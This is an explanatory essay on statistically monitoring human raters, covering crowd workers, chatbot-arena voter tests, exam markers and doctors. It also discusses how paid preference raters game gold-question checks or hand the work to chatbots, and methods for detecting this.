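A calculation can show how often a chart should flag a careful rater, but real people also have bad days, improve with practice and get harder work. Researchers and employers have tried monitors on crowd workers, website voters, exam markers and doctors. Few of them counted both the real changes a monitor caught and the people it wrongly flagged, so their experience is more useful for learning what goes wrong in practice than for choosing an alarm threshold.

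### Crowd workers

Kern, Thies and Satzger (2010), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human-based Electronic Services*, adapted a factory inspection plan to crowd work. They paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent a time to type out 1,176 handwritten words, with ten people typing each word. Thirty-six workers, who had first typed ten test words without a mistake, produced 11,760 answers in under three hours. They then ran the plan on the stored answers to see what it would have done.

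The plan starts by inspecting every answer a worker gives. After a set number of correct answers in a row, it inspects only a random fraction, but it returns to full inspection after a single wrong answer. In the main test, the set number was six and the fraction was about one in four. To inspect an answer, the system collected other workers' answers to the same word, giving more weight to accurate workers, until the estimated probability that one answer was correct reached 99%.

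The aim was to keep errors in the final output to 5%. The error rate averaged 4.9% over ten simulated runs, but only six met the limit. The plan inspected 39% of the words and used 1.52 answers per word, compared with 2.25 when the system inspected every word. A stricter limit of 2.5% could not be met because several workers sometimes agreed on a wrong reading, such as "five" for "fine".

For a worker who gets a share p of items wrong, the plan inspects this share of the work in the long run:

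share inspected = 1 / (1 + (1/f − 1)(1 − p)^i)

Here i is the required run of correct answers and f is the fraction inspected afterwards. With the same settings, the plan would inspect 38% of the labels of a careful rater who fails 10% of checks, 74% for a rater who is careless on half the items, and 96% for one who clicks at random. Careless raters are checked more, without anyone having to decide whether to accuse them. But even the careful rater needs more than seven times as many checks as under a scheme that makes one label in twenty a gold question. Kern and colleagues also limit the method to tasks with a single correct result, which rules out most preference labels. They used real answers but did not test whether the plan could detect workers who had changed.

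Feldman and Bernstein (2014), in *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, tried to detect a drop in quality from fifteen traces of workers' behaviour, using a method inspired by factory control charts. They rate the method's potential for real-time detection as high but call their results preliminary. The abstract of their two-page paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and does not specify whether the workers' quality fell naturally or the researchers made it fall. Goyal and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because traces added less than one percentage point to predictions based on workers' past accuracy.

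In *An online statistical quality control framework for performance management in crowdsourcing*, Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2017) estimated each worker's performance with a statistical model and used control limits to decide whether to keep or remove the worker. They tested this on a real dataset and report that it helped to maintain accuracy. This is weak evidence that the method detects change, because removing workers who performed poorly from the start would also maintain accuracy.

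The same team later designed a chart for contact-centre staff who check whether two customer records belong to the same person. In Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2019), *Quality Management of Workers in an In-House Crowdsourcing-Based Framework for Deduplication*, the system estimates a worker's error rate after each batch from gold questions and agreement with colleagues. It compares the latest rate with a weighted average of the worker's recent and older rates. A worker within the inner limits stays. Outside them, the system removes the worker if any of three things is true:

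- The latest error rate is outside a wider pair of limits.
- The previous batch was also outside the inner limits.
- The error rate jumped too far between the two batches.

If too few people remain, the system brings back the least inaccurate of those it removed.

Using several rules is meant to reduce wrongful removals, but the paper demonstrates them only on invented numbers. The limits are symmetrical, so a worker can also be removed when their error rate falls sharply. Another weakness is that the average includes the latest batch, so the limits shift as a worker's performance slowly declines.

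In *Dynamically monitoring crowd-worker's reliability with interval-valued labels*, workers give a range instead of a single answer, and a moving window tracks how reliable their recent ranges are. In tests on four benchmark datasets, removing the "possible attackers" identified this way improved the combined labels. The abstract does not report how many of the removed workers were honest. None of these five projects appears to have measured how many workers really got worse, how many of them the monitor caught and how long it took.

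### Voters on public websites

Chatbot Arena can't use gold questions, because visitors write their own requests. It compares each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models instead. The test that Chiang and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Look up all earlier votes on the pair of models that the visitor has just judged. A vote for the first model counts as 0 and a vote for the second as 1, with the order coming from a fixed list of models.
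2. Calculate a p-value, which is the share of votes, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. If 20 of 99 earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of 21/100, or 0.21. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1.
3. Combine the visitor's p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 × ln(p) over all the votes. The vote for the second model in this example adds 3.1 to the total, and a vote for the first adds nothing.
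4. At five random points in the visitor's first 100 votes, compare the total with a limit, and flag the visitor if the total has reached it.

After j votes, the limit is the value that a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/5. The site chooses α, the false-alarm probability it will accept for each visitor, and divides it by five because it tests each visitor five times. Testing at random times makes it harder for a dishonest visitor to plan how to evade detection.

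Chiang and colleagues tried the test on fifty people. They picked out 25 visitors by hand whose messages were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and chose 25 ordinary visitors at random from those with at least fifty votes. With α at 10%, these were the results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous visitors | 13 | 12 |
| Ordinary visitors | 1 | 24 |

Of the 14 visitors the test flagged, 13 were anomalous. The paper calls this share a true positive rate of 90%, but a true positive rate is the share of anomalous visitors who were flagged, which was 13 of 25. The 12 it missed turned out to behave normally some of the time. The test also wrongly flagged one of the 25 ordinary visitors, or 4%. With so few people, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 28% to 69%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

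Half the people in the trial were anomalous, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be on the site. If only 1% of visitors were anomalous and the error rates were the same, about one flag in nine would be right.

The formula is also poor at catching people who click at random. Suppose a visitor judges twenty pairs like the one in the example, where a fifth of earlier voters preferred the second model. The limit after twenty votes is 60.4, which the visitor would reach only by choosing the unpopular model all twenty times. Someone flipping a coin would choose it about ten times, for a total of only 31. The test can catch a coin-flipper only if most of the pairs are very one-sided, and Arena deliberately pairs many models of similar quality.

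Most visitors also leave before they can be checked. At the time, the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 visitors, an average of fewer than three each. A visitor who casts three votes has a 14% chance of reaching any of the five checks. Chiang and colleagues also tried more rigorous versions based on e-values, the theory behind e-detectors, but found they had too little power to detect anomalous visitors.

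Other sites have since copied Arena's test. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. The site's public leaderboard includes only votes from people who pass the test, but the paper doesn't report how many failed.

The SciArena team also checked the quality of votes directly. During the site's trial phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two publications, cast 20,832 votes after an hour of training. When some of them judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 133 votes from the wider public and judged 9% to be wrong.

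The 94% figure can help in designing self-consistency checks. If careful raters repeat their verdict that often, raters who are careless on half the items will repeat theirs about 72% of the time. Each repeated pair then gives 0.24 nats of evidence, compared with 0.154 for a gold question in the running example. However, researchers judging answers to questions in their own field may be more consistent than ordinary raters, and some may have remembered their first verdict.

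Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, used a simpler test on a site where people compare 3D models that AI systems generated from pictures. Visitors log in, and a binomial test compares each account's rate of agreement with the majority to the rate expected of an ordinary voter. The site flags an account if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. By the end of May 2025, 8,096 accounts had cast 123,243 votes, and the test had flagged 31 of the accounts.

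With a limit that strict, chance alone would flag less than one account across all accounts. But most accounts cast too few votes for the test to detect a problem. Suppose ordinary voters side with the majority 70% of the time. A voter who opposed the majority every time would need ten votes to reach the limit, and the median account cast only eight. Someone who clicked at random would typically need about 110 votes, and only 3.7% of accounts cast more than fifty. Ebert reports that 99.75% of users were authentic, but 31 flags among 8,096 accounts would leave 99.62%. Neither figure rules out a large number of careless voters whom the test could not detect.

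A flagged voter may also be honest. Ebert found that the site's voters favour models that look attractive, whereas professionals who animate or edit 3D models need a clean underlying structure. A professional who always voted for clean structure could therefore look like a fraud.

All these tests check for unusual voters rather than for changes in a voter. A person with rare but steady tastes can fail from the start, while a careful voter who starts clicking at random may pass for a long time. Arena never resets its total and makes no checks after the hundredth vote, so it misses any later change. The comparison with earlier voters also assumes that the public's standards stay the same, although Arena's voters became harsher. To detect change, a site would have to compare voters' recent votes with their own earlier ones, which is possible only for the few who vote often.

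### Exam markers

Exam boards have a longer record of monitoring people who make difficult judgments. They mix seeded scripts, which experts have already scored, into markers' ordinary work. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, boards use the results to decide whether to retrain markers, rescore their work or dismiss them.

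*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines a US English exam that about 1.7 million students took in spring 2017. The study covers 1,329 markers who scored short written answers 0, 1 or 2. One script in twenty was seeded, the same proportion as gold questions in the running example. The markers gave 644,670 scores to these seeded scripts, or about 485 per marker.

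On average, the markers' scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points. This average and the spread of the differences imply that about 86% of scores matched exactly. If a marker scored half the scripts at random, matches would fall to about 60%, since a random choice among three scores is right a third of the time. Each script would then give about 0.21 nats of evidence, slightly more than a gold question with two answers.

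The markers as a group became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individual markers varied, and a model that gave each one a separate trend fitted the data much better. The paper also describes considerable variation from day to day, but its evidence for this is weaker because the model allows each marker only a straight-line trend, and the predicted accuracy on a given day also depends on which scripts the marker saw.

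Differences between scripts explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 3% for differences between markers and 1% for differences between teams. A marker who gets several awkward scripts in a row can therefore look careless, so a chart needs to adjust for difficulty. Markers' experience and education made no difference to accuracy. Evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts, by about one extra point of disagreement per eighty scripts.

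This is good evidence that a large, well-run workforce can stay accurate, but it doesn't show what would happen without monitoring. Every marker had passed a test, and supervisors reread the work of those who did badly on seeded scripts. The study also covers weeks, not months. On average, markers gave a score 16 days after starting on that question. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers a longer period and reports that changes in strictness between 2016 and 2018 moved students' results by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company, so it has an interest in that result.

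Earlier studies did find that individual markers drift. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, while others began to use the points on the scale differently. Preference raters could likewise become less accurate or use verdicts such as "slightly better" more often, and a chart that tracks only one of these changes can miss the other.

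Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to correct drift while it was happening. They followed the markers of an essay in California's Golden State Examination through five successive periods and gave feedback to table leaders, who passed it on to the markers. Strict and lenient markers both drifted towards the average. Some of this may be chance, because the most extreme early estimates of severity usually include some luck.

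The planned comparison with markers who got no feedback failed, probably because of contamination between the groups. A vendor testing feedback on its raters could have the same problem if the two groups share a supervisor or a chat channel. Assigning whole teams to each group would reduce the risk but would require many teams. Agreement checks are also harder to interpret when raters converge, because they will agree more often whether or not their labels have improved.

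ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, has published several accounts of how it monitors scoring. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, propose methods for detecting changes in how strictly people and software score essays. *Monitoring Individual Rater Performance for the TOEIC Speaking and Writing Tests* (2013) describes procedures already in use for individual markers of an English test. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (2018) applies Shewhart charts to human and automated scores of spoken answers. These works show that testing organizations build routine checks for drift, but their abstracts give no false-alarm rates or detection delays.

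### How rescoring can create false drift

Exam boards also check for drift by having markers rescore old scripts. This is the same idea as saving preference items and showing them to raters months later. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that the result depends on how the board chooses the scripts.

Suppose 80% of scripts are good and 20% are weak, and markers always judge 90% of each kind correctly, so they pass 74% of the scripts. A year later, the exam board takes equal numbers of passed and failed scripts and has them marked again. Nearly a third of the failed scripts were good ones that markers had misjudged, and most of these now pass. Very few of the passed scripts were weak. The pass rate in this sample rises from 50% to 61%, although the markers haven't changed. If the board had chosen the scripts at random, the pass rate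 would have stayed at 74%.

Boards often have good reason to choose equal numbers, because a random sample may contain too few scripts with rare scores. For equal-number samples, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend instead taking all the scripts that first received a particular score and comparing their new scores with those that a second marker gave to similar scripts at the original session. In their simulations of 78,750 combinations of conditions, only this kind of comparison was effective. It detected drift well and gave slightly fewer false alarms than intended.

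A company that monitors preference raters could easily make the same mistake. If it fills half of a repeat test with pairs on which raters had rejected both answers, the rejection rate will fall the second time because some of the earlier rejections were slips. Raters will then appear to have become more lenient. The company can avoid this by choosing saved pairs without looking at earlier labels, or by collecting two labels for each pair at the start so that it has the right comparison later.

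### Surgeons and family doctors

Doctors have used CUSUM charts on their own results since at least the 1990s. De Leval and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, studied 104 operations on newborns with a heart defect after several deaths had occurred close together. They proposed counting near misses, such as having to put a child back on the heart-lung machine, as well as deaths.

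Near misses help because deaths are usually too rare to reveal a change quickly. If a surgeon's death rate doubles from 2% to 4%, each operation gives about 0.008 nats of evidence, so collecting the 4.6 nats that thirty gold questions provide takes about 580 operations. If near misses happen in 10% of operations and double to 20%, about 100 operations are enough.

The best-known argument for monitoring doctors is the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients over more than two decades. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had killed 215. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin and colleagues (2003) tested whether CUSUM charts of death rates could identify such a doctor, using records for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. They set the threshold to detect a large rise in mortality 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

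Among 1,009 doctors, a rate of 5% means about fifty false alarms. If one of the doctors were a murderer, only about 2% of the alarms would be right. In the real data, 33 doctors crossed the threshold. The researchers suggested that poor records or differences in how many patients died in nursing homes or hospices could explain these results. Mohammed and colleagues (2004) investigated two doctors flagged by work for the inquiry and found that a high number of nursing-home patients was a plausible explanation for the extra deaths.

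These doctors had not necessarily changed, and their patients differed from other doctors' patients in ways the charts did not fully adjust for. A preference rater who gets an unusual share of difficult legal or medical questions is in a similar position. A false alarm can likewise make a manager suspect a rater who has done nothing wrong, though the harm is much smaller than it would be for a doctor.

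### What carries over to preference labels

Exam marking is the closest model for a company that buys preference labels. Markers work through large numbers of items, and a 5% share of seeded scripts was practical for more than a thousand markers. The main difference is that exam markers have a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score, while no comparable rule could decide which of two poems about goldfish is better. The Center for Assessment describes research in which more precise rubrics improved agreement by up to 30%, for example by specifying that an answer must include the required concept and two supporting details.

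Chiang and colleagues had graduate students compare pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts online. Two of these experts agreed 90% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo faced a much weaker model, but only 79% of the time when it faced GPT-3.5 Turbo. An audit that compares a rater's labels with an expert's would need about 30 pairs of the first kind to collect 4.6 nats of evidence that the rater had become careless on half the items, or about 80 pairs of the second kind.

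| | Exam marking | Surgery and family medicine | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor counts | Matches with expert scores | Deaths and near misses | Gold questions, repeats and agreement |
| How clear a failure is | Fairly clear, with a rubric | Death is certain, but its cause may not be | Often a matter of taste |
| How quickly evidence arrives | Hundreds of checks per marker in weeks | Slowly, because deaths are rare | About fifty checks a week for a busy rater |
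| Common innocent explanation | Awkward scripts | Sicker or older patients | Closer pairs or new instructions |

A hospital knows for certain whether a patient died, but it may wait years for enough deaths to judge a surgeon. A company collecting preference labels can check a busy rater fifty times in a week, although it can't always be sure that a failed check was a mistake. Because the company can add checks cheaply, it has a better chance than the hospital of detecting a real change quickly.

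AI developers have published very little about how such monitoring works in practice. The Allen Institute for AI, which helps to run SciArena and also develops its own language models, describes the site's voter test and quality checks but not how often voters fail. NVIDIA's and Meta's accounts of their preference datasets cover subjects such as agreement between raters, filtering and changes between batches. Neither appears to report how many raters a monitor flagged, how many of those had actually become careless, or how many labels they produced before anyone noticed. Data workers' accounts suggest that vendors run automated systems that suspend people, so some vendors probably have the records needed to calculate these figures.

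## How monitored raters respond and game the checks

Monitoring may change how carefully raters work, but the calculations so far assume it does not. Raters know that companies check them, and their pay or job may depend on the results. Some may do just enough to pass, learn to recognise the checks or hand the work to a chatbot.

### Why a bonus pulls effort towards the pass mark

Liu and colleagues model a rater who weighs pay against effort and chooses the commitment level η that best balances the two. The company sees only the results of n checks, not η itself, and pays a bonus if the rater passes enough of them.

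Suppose the bonus is $200 a month for passing at least 80% of gold questions. Judging every item carefully takes effort the rater values at $100, and partial care takes proportionally less. The table shows the rater's best choice.

| Gold questions a month | Pass rate the rater aims for | Items judged with care | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it at a constant 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
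| 50 | 89% | 97% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 86% | 89% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 83% | 0.5% | practically zero |

With 50 check questions, a rater can easily miss the bonus through bad luck, so a wide safety margin is worth the effort. With 1,000, a margin of three points is enough. If the rater's effort stayed the same, the chance of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially as the company added check questions. A rater who adjusts works less and gives up most of that reduction in risk.

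The argument of Liu and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Extra care pays off most near the pass mark, where it can decide whether the rater gets the bonus. The value of extra care therefore follows a bell curve centred near the mark, and its width shrinks like 1/√n.
2. The rater adds care until a little more would cost more than it adds to the expected bonus. That point lies above the mark, at a distance proportional to √(log n / n).
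3. At that distance, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck is proportional to 1/√(n log n).
4. Most people dislike gambling with their pay, so the company has to pay more to make up for the risk. This extra cost shrinks at the same rate.

The company can recover the lost care by raising the pass mark, but it still has to pay for the risk. The rate 1/√(n log n) therefore describes how far the company falls short of an ideal arrangement where it could see η directly, not the share of wrong labels. In earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, the shortfall shrank exponentially because people could choose only among a few levels of effort. For example, a rater who must either judge everything carefully or click at random cannot reduce effort slightly.

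If pay rises in proportion to the measured pass rate, there is no threshold for raters to settle just above, because an extra percentage point earns the same at 70% as at 89%. In the example, full care raises the pass rate by 40 points, so paying slightly more than $2.50 a point makes full care worthwhile. Luck then moves the monthly payment by about $11 with 50 gold questions and $2 with 1,000, compared with $29 and $14 under the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks like 1/n under proportional pay, and that no other contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. The company must lower the base pay, however, because someone who clicks at random would still earn about $125 from the proportional part.

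### Staying just above the alarm

Similarly, the running total on a CUSUM chart tuned to detect a fall from 90% to 70% doesn't trend upward until the pass rate drops below about 81%. A rater who normally passes 90% of gold questions could therefore flip a coin on one item in five and still pass 82%, just above that level.

A run of failures can still push that rater's total over the threshold and trigger an alarm. Someone who is careless on only one item in eight is much less likely to trigger one. They pass 85% of checks and trigger an alarm about every 580 checks, or twelve weeks. If the company then gives them 50 extra gold questions and acts only on ten or more failures, it will act after about one alarm in five, so the rater could continue for more than a year.

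The damage is limited, since only about one label in sixteen differs from what the rater would have chosen with care, but the company is paying for careful work on every item. A chart tuned to a smaller fall would leave less room for such lapses, but it would take longer to detect a large fall. The company should also keep the running total private, because a rater who could see it would know when a lapse was least likely to trigger an alarm.

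### Workers who ignored the pass mark

Hata and colleagues tested whether workers lower their effort to the required standard. They hired 1,134 people on Mechanical Turk, who made 676,628 judgments about whether short descriptions matched parts of images. About one in twenty judgments was on a gold question, the same share as in the running example.

Hata and colleagues randomly assigned each worker a standard of 96% or 70%. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold questions that they had answered correctly. If the rating fell below the standard, the researchers rejected the worker's latest task unless the worker had answered all three of its gold questions correctly. They showed some workers their rating and the standard, while others learned only whether each task had been accepted.

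| Required standard | Average accuracy, rating visible | Average accuracy, rating hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the standard nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Workers who could see the 70% standard had plenty of room to slacken, since someone whose accuracy had dropped to 85% would have been below it only 1% to 3% of the time. Yet the group's accuracy stayed at about 94%.

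The strict standard removed workers without making the others more careful. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed a 96% rating, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Many of them were probably ordinary, careful workers. A worker whose true accuracy is 94% will miss two or more of 30 gold questions 54% of the time, and two misses are enough to fall below 96%.

### Which result fits preference work

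The theory assumes that raters know roughly how their effort affects their pay, and that they value saving effort. In the experiment, a judgment took about four seconds, so carelessness saved very little time. The average worker did only ten tasks, or about forty minutes of work, which left little time to learn how careless they could be and still pass the checks. Rejected work could also lower a worker's approval rating and keep them from getting other jobs.

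Paid preference work gives raters more reason to adjust their effort. Comparing two long answers can take ten minutes, and someone who does it for months has time to learn what the company tolerates. The theory is therefore a better guide to which way incentives push raters in long jobs, especially when the bonus is large. But the experiment is the only direct evidence here of what people did, and it suggests that many will keep working normally even when they could safely do less. A company should plan for some raters, but not all, to be strategic.

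Hata and colleagues suggest using fewer gold questions for workers who have proved reliable. Every task in their experiment contained three gold questions, so it doesn't show that using fewer is safe over a long job.

Some raters have motives that neither the model nor the experiment covers. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A rater who always picked the worse answer would fail about 90% of gold questions, and a CUSUM chart would flag them after about seven checks. Repeating pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rater would give the same wrong label both times.

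### Checks that raters can't anticipate

Researchers have found that workers can recognise gold questions that a company reuses too often. Liu and colleagues cite this work in their paper on golden questions as a reason not to rely on only a few. A rater who recognises 80% of the gold questions and guesses on everything else will pass 90% of the gold questions, the same as a careful rater.

Open voting sites are also vulnerable. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) showed that people could manipulate Chatbot Arena's rankings. Carelessness alone could also distort rankings. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a public dataset with random ones, two of the three models they examined moved five places. They warn that careless votes are hard to tell from honest disagreement, since even four committed students often disagreed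 about answers to open-ended questions. They suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

The most important defence for a company that controls its items is a steady supply of fresh gold questions that look like ordinary items. Hata and colleagues made 11,290 different ones. The average worker saw about 31 and had a 4% chance of seeing any twice. A preference rater who answers 50 gold questions a week would see each question in a pool of 100 about every two weeks. Avoiding repeats for a year would take 2,600 questions. The company can use the same 2,600 for all its raters, but it should retire each question after a while in case raters share the answers.

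Charting new questions separately also helps. The rater who recognises old questions would pass only half of the new ones. If they got ten new questions a week, a CUSUM chart of those results alone would trigger an alarm in about a week and a half, while the chart of all the results would show nothing unusual.

The timing of checks should be random as well. If every twentieth item were a gold question, a rater could be careful on that item and guess on the other nineteen. If each item instead had a 5% chance of being a gold question, the rater couldn't use the time since the last check to predict the next one. Chatbot Arena's voter test uses random times for the same reason.

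Using several independent signals makes gaming even harder. Memorising the official answers doesn't help a rater on new repeated pairs, and well-chosen gold questions expose a rater who always picks the longer answer. But if each signal has its own threshold, adding signals increases false alarms. Averaging four e-detectors avoids this, but if only one detector responds to the change, detection takes about nine more gold questions.

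New accounts have no record to compare with, so a company could require them to answer at least 16 of 20 gold questions correctly before any paid work. A careful rater would pass this test 96% of the time, a rater who is careless on half the items 24%, and a rater who clicks at random 0.6%. The company could then make one item in five a gold question for the first few hundred labels. If a rater began clicking at random straight after the test, a CUSUM chart would catch them after about 75 labels instead of 300.

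An entrance test proves little if someone else takes it, or if a chatbot does.

### How many raters use a chatbot

The best figures on chatbot use by crowd workers come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a chatbot to summarise research abstracts. Two years later, *A Penny for Your Prompts* estimated chatbot use at more than 80% on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific, using a short survey that included written answers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for paid preference raters.

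Cox's report of September 2026 shows that contractors have used AI to do work for OpenAI, but not how common this is. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that the company often dismissed people for it. Another showed Cox what they said was their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a vendor whose contracts forbid using chatbots to complete projects. Mercor said it removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to an internal document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so if even a few percent used AI, that would be hundreds of people.

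Asking people not to use AI may help a little. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged four of 50 people on Prolific for suspected AI use in the ordinary survey and none of the 50 who were asked not to use it, a difference small enough to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers also tried blocking copy and paste. Suspected chatbot use fell from 84% but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

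### Why a chatbot's labels pass the checks

An agreement check could favour a chatbot's labels over an honest crowd worker's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared chatbots with 165 crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from 14 research papers. Agreement between the chatbots and the original human annotators closely followed agreement among the annotators. The crowd workers agreed with the annotators less often.

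In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) could statistically distinguish a chatbot from a human annotator when both judged political claims, but not when both rated films.

The evidence on preference labels comes from *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. A company that checked raters against experts could easily have mistaken GPT-4 for a very good rater.

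Gold questions and repeated pairs are no better protection, because a modern chatbot will usually pass both. If a rater who passed 90% of gold questions hands the work to a chatbot that passes 97%, a chart designed to detect falls in the pass rate will miss the change. A chart designed to detect improvements could catch it, but each gold question would add only 0.037 nats of evidence, so reaching 4.6 nats would take about 126 questions. Even then, the rater might just have improved.

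Checks will still catch some raters who use a chatbot for only part of the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Current chatbots answered the same question correctly, so these people may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. A preference rater who has a chatbot write the justification but picks the winner at random would fail about half the gold questions.

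### Detecting copied judgments

When raters write justifications, reviewers can check the text for signs of AI use. Under the guidance that Cox obtained, OpenAI's reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help others avoid detection. This secrecy also makes it hard for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves.

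Completion time is a doubtful sign of chatbot use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected chatbot users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for other participants, but this difference could have been chance. Copying the questions and pasting in outside text were more informative signs. Odd answers to simple questions also helped. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". The researchers had no proof of who had used a chatbot, so they could not calculate a true error rate for any of these signs. They would also have missed people who copied text by hand from a second device.

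Researchers who need human labels combine several precautions against chatbot use. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. They acknowledge that no such procedure can completely rule out chatbot use.

A bare preference label has no wording to analyse. Zhang and colleagues instead look for information in a rater's labels that a chatbot could not have supplied. The company has a chatbot label the items itself and groups together all those on which it gave the same answer. Within each group, it calculates

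score = agreement with another rater on the same item − agreement on two different items

Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A for a group of pairs. On half of these pairs 95% of careful people also prefer A, and on the other half only 45% do. Comparing three kinds of rater with a careful colleague gives these results:

| Rater | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
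|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70.5% | 58% | 12.5 points |
| Copies the chatbot | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score distinguishes careful raters from raters who copy the chatbot, because two careful people tend to disagree with the chatbot on the same items. Ordinary agreement hardly separates the two groups. The same calculation could detect other shortcuts that the company can observe, such as always choosing the longer answer.

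Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of the raters in real datasets with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly repeated the most common label. On the preference data, a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time. For four older methods, the figure was 65% to 70%. The advantage was largest when many raters copied GPT-4, which makes ordinary agreement misleading.

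A score that correctly ranks a cheater and an honest rater 85% of the time is still far too inaccurate for automatic dismissal. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half the cheaters also flags about 7% of honest raters. In a pool of 1,000 with fifty cheaters, it would flag 25 cheaters and 68 honest people. Raters in the dataset labelled about 180 items on average, so a longer record might separate the groups better.

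The company also has to guess which chatbot raters are using, because labels from a different model removed less of the copied information. The test used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, and if newer ones disagree with people less often, fewer items will reveal a difference. The method also doesn't reliably catch a rater who forms an opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's. The company can best use it to decide who should get a closer look, such as a short live session in which the rater explains a few choices.

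### Honest raters who follow the majority

Paying raters for agreement can also distort the labels of people who never cheat. Suppose 84% of careful people prefer answer A. Raters who give their own opinions will agree with one another 73% of the time, but a rater who picks the answer most people would choose will agree with them 84% of the time. Predicting the majority's answer takes as much care as giving an honest opinion, and perhaps more.

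If half the raters do this, A wins 92% of the labels instead of 84%. The gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores grows from 1.7 to 2.4, so the reward model overestimates how strongly people prefer A. If everyone does it, the minority's opinion disappears from the data. None of the usual charts would raise an alarm, because agreement rises and results on gold questions and repeated pairs probably improve.

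Visible suggestions can have a similar effect without any reward. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a chatbot. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often accepted the suggestions, which moved the overall mix of labels towards the chatbot's. AI models graded against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working alone. A vendor that shows raters a suggested answer to save time could therefore get higher agreement scores from labels that reflect less human judgment.

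The simplest precautions are to avoid tying pay to agreement on matters of taste and to hide other people's answers and chatbot suggestions until the rater has chosen. The company can also collect new labels on saved pairs that originally split careful raters about 60 to 40. With 400 new labels, chance typically moves the majority's share by about two and a half points, so a rise to 70% would be strong evidence that raters' choices had become more alike. New instructions could have the same effect, so the company should check what it changed before concluding that raters are guessing which answers it wants.
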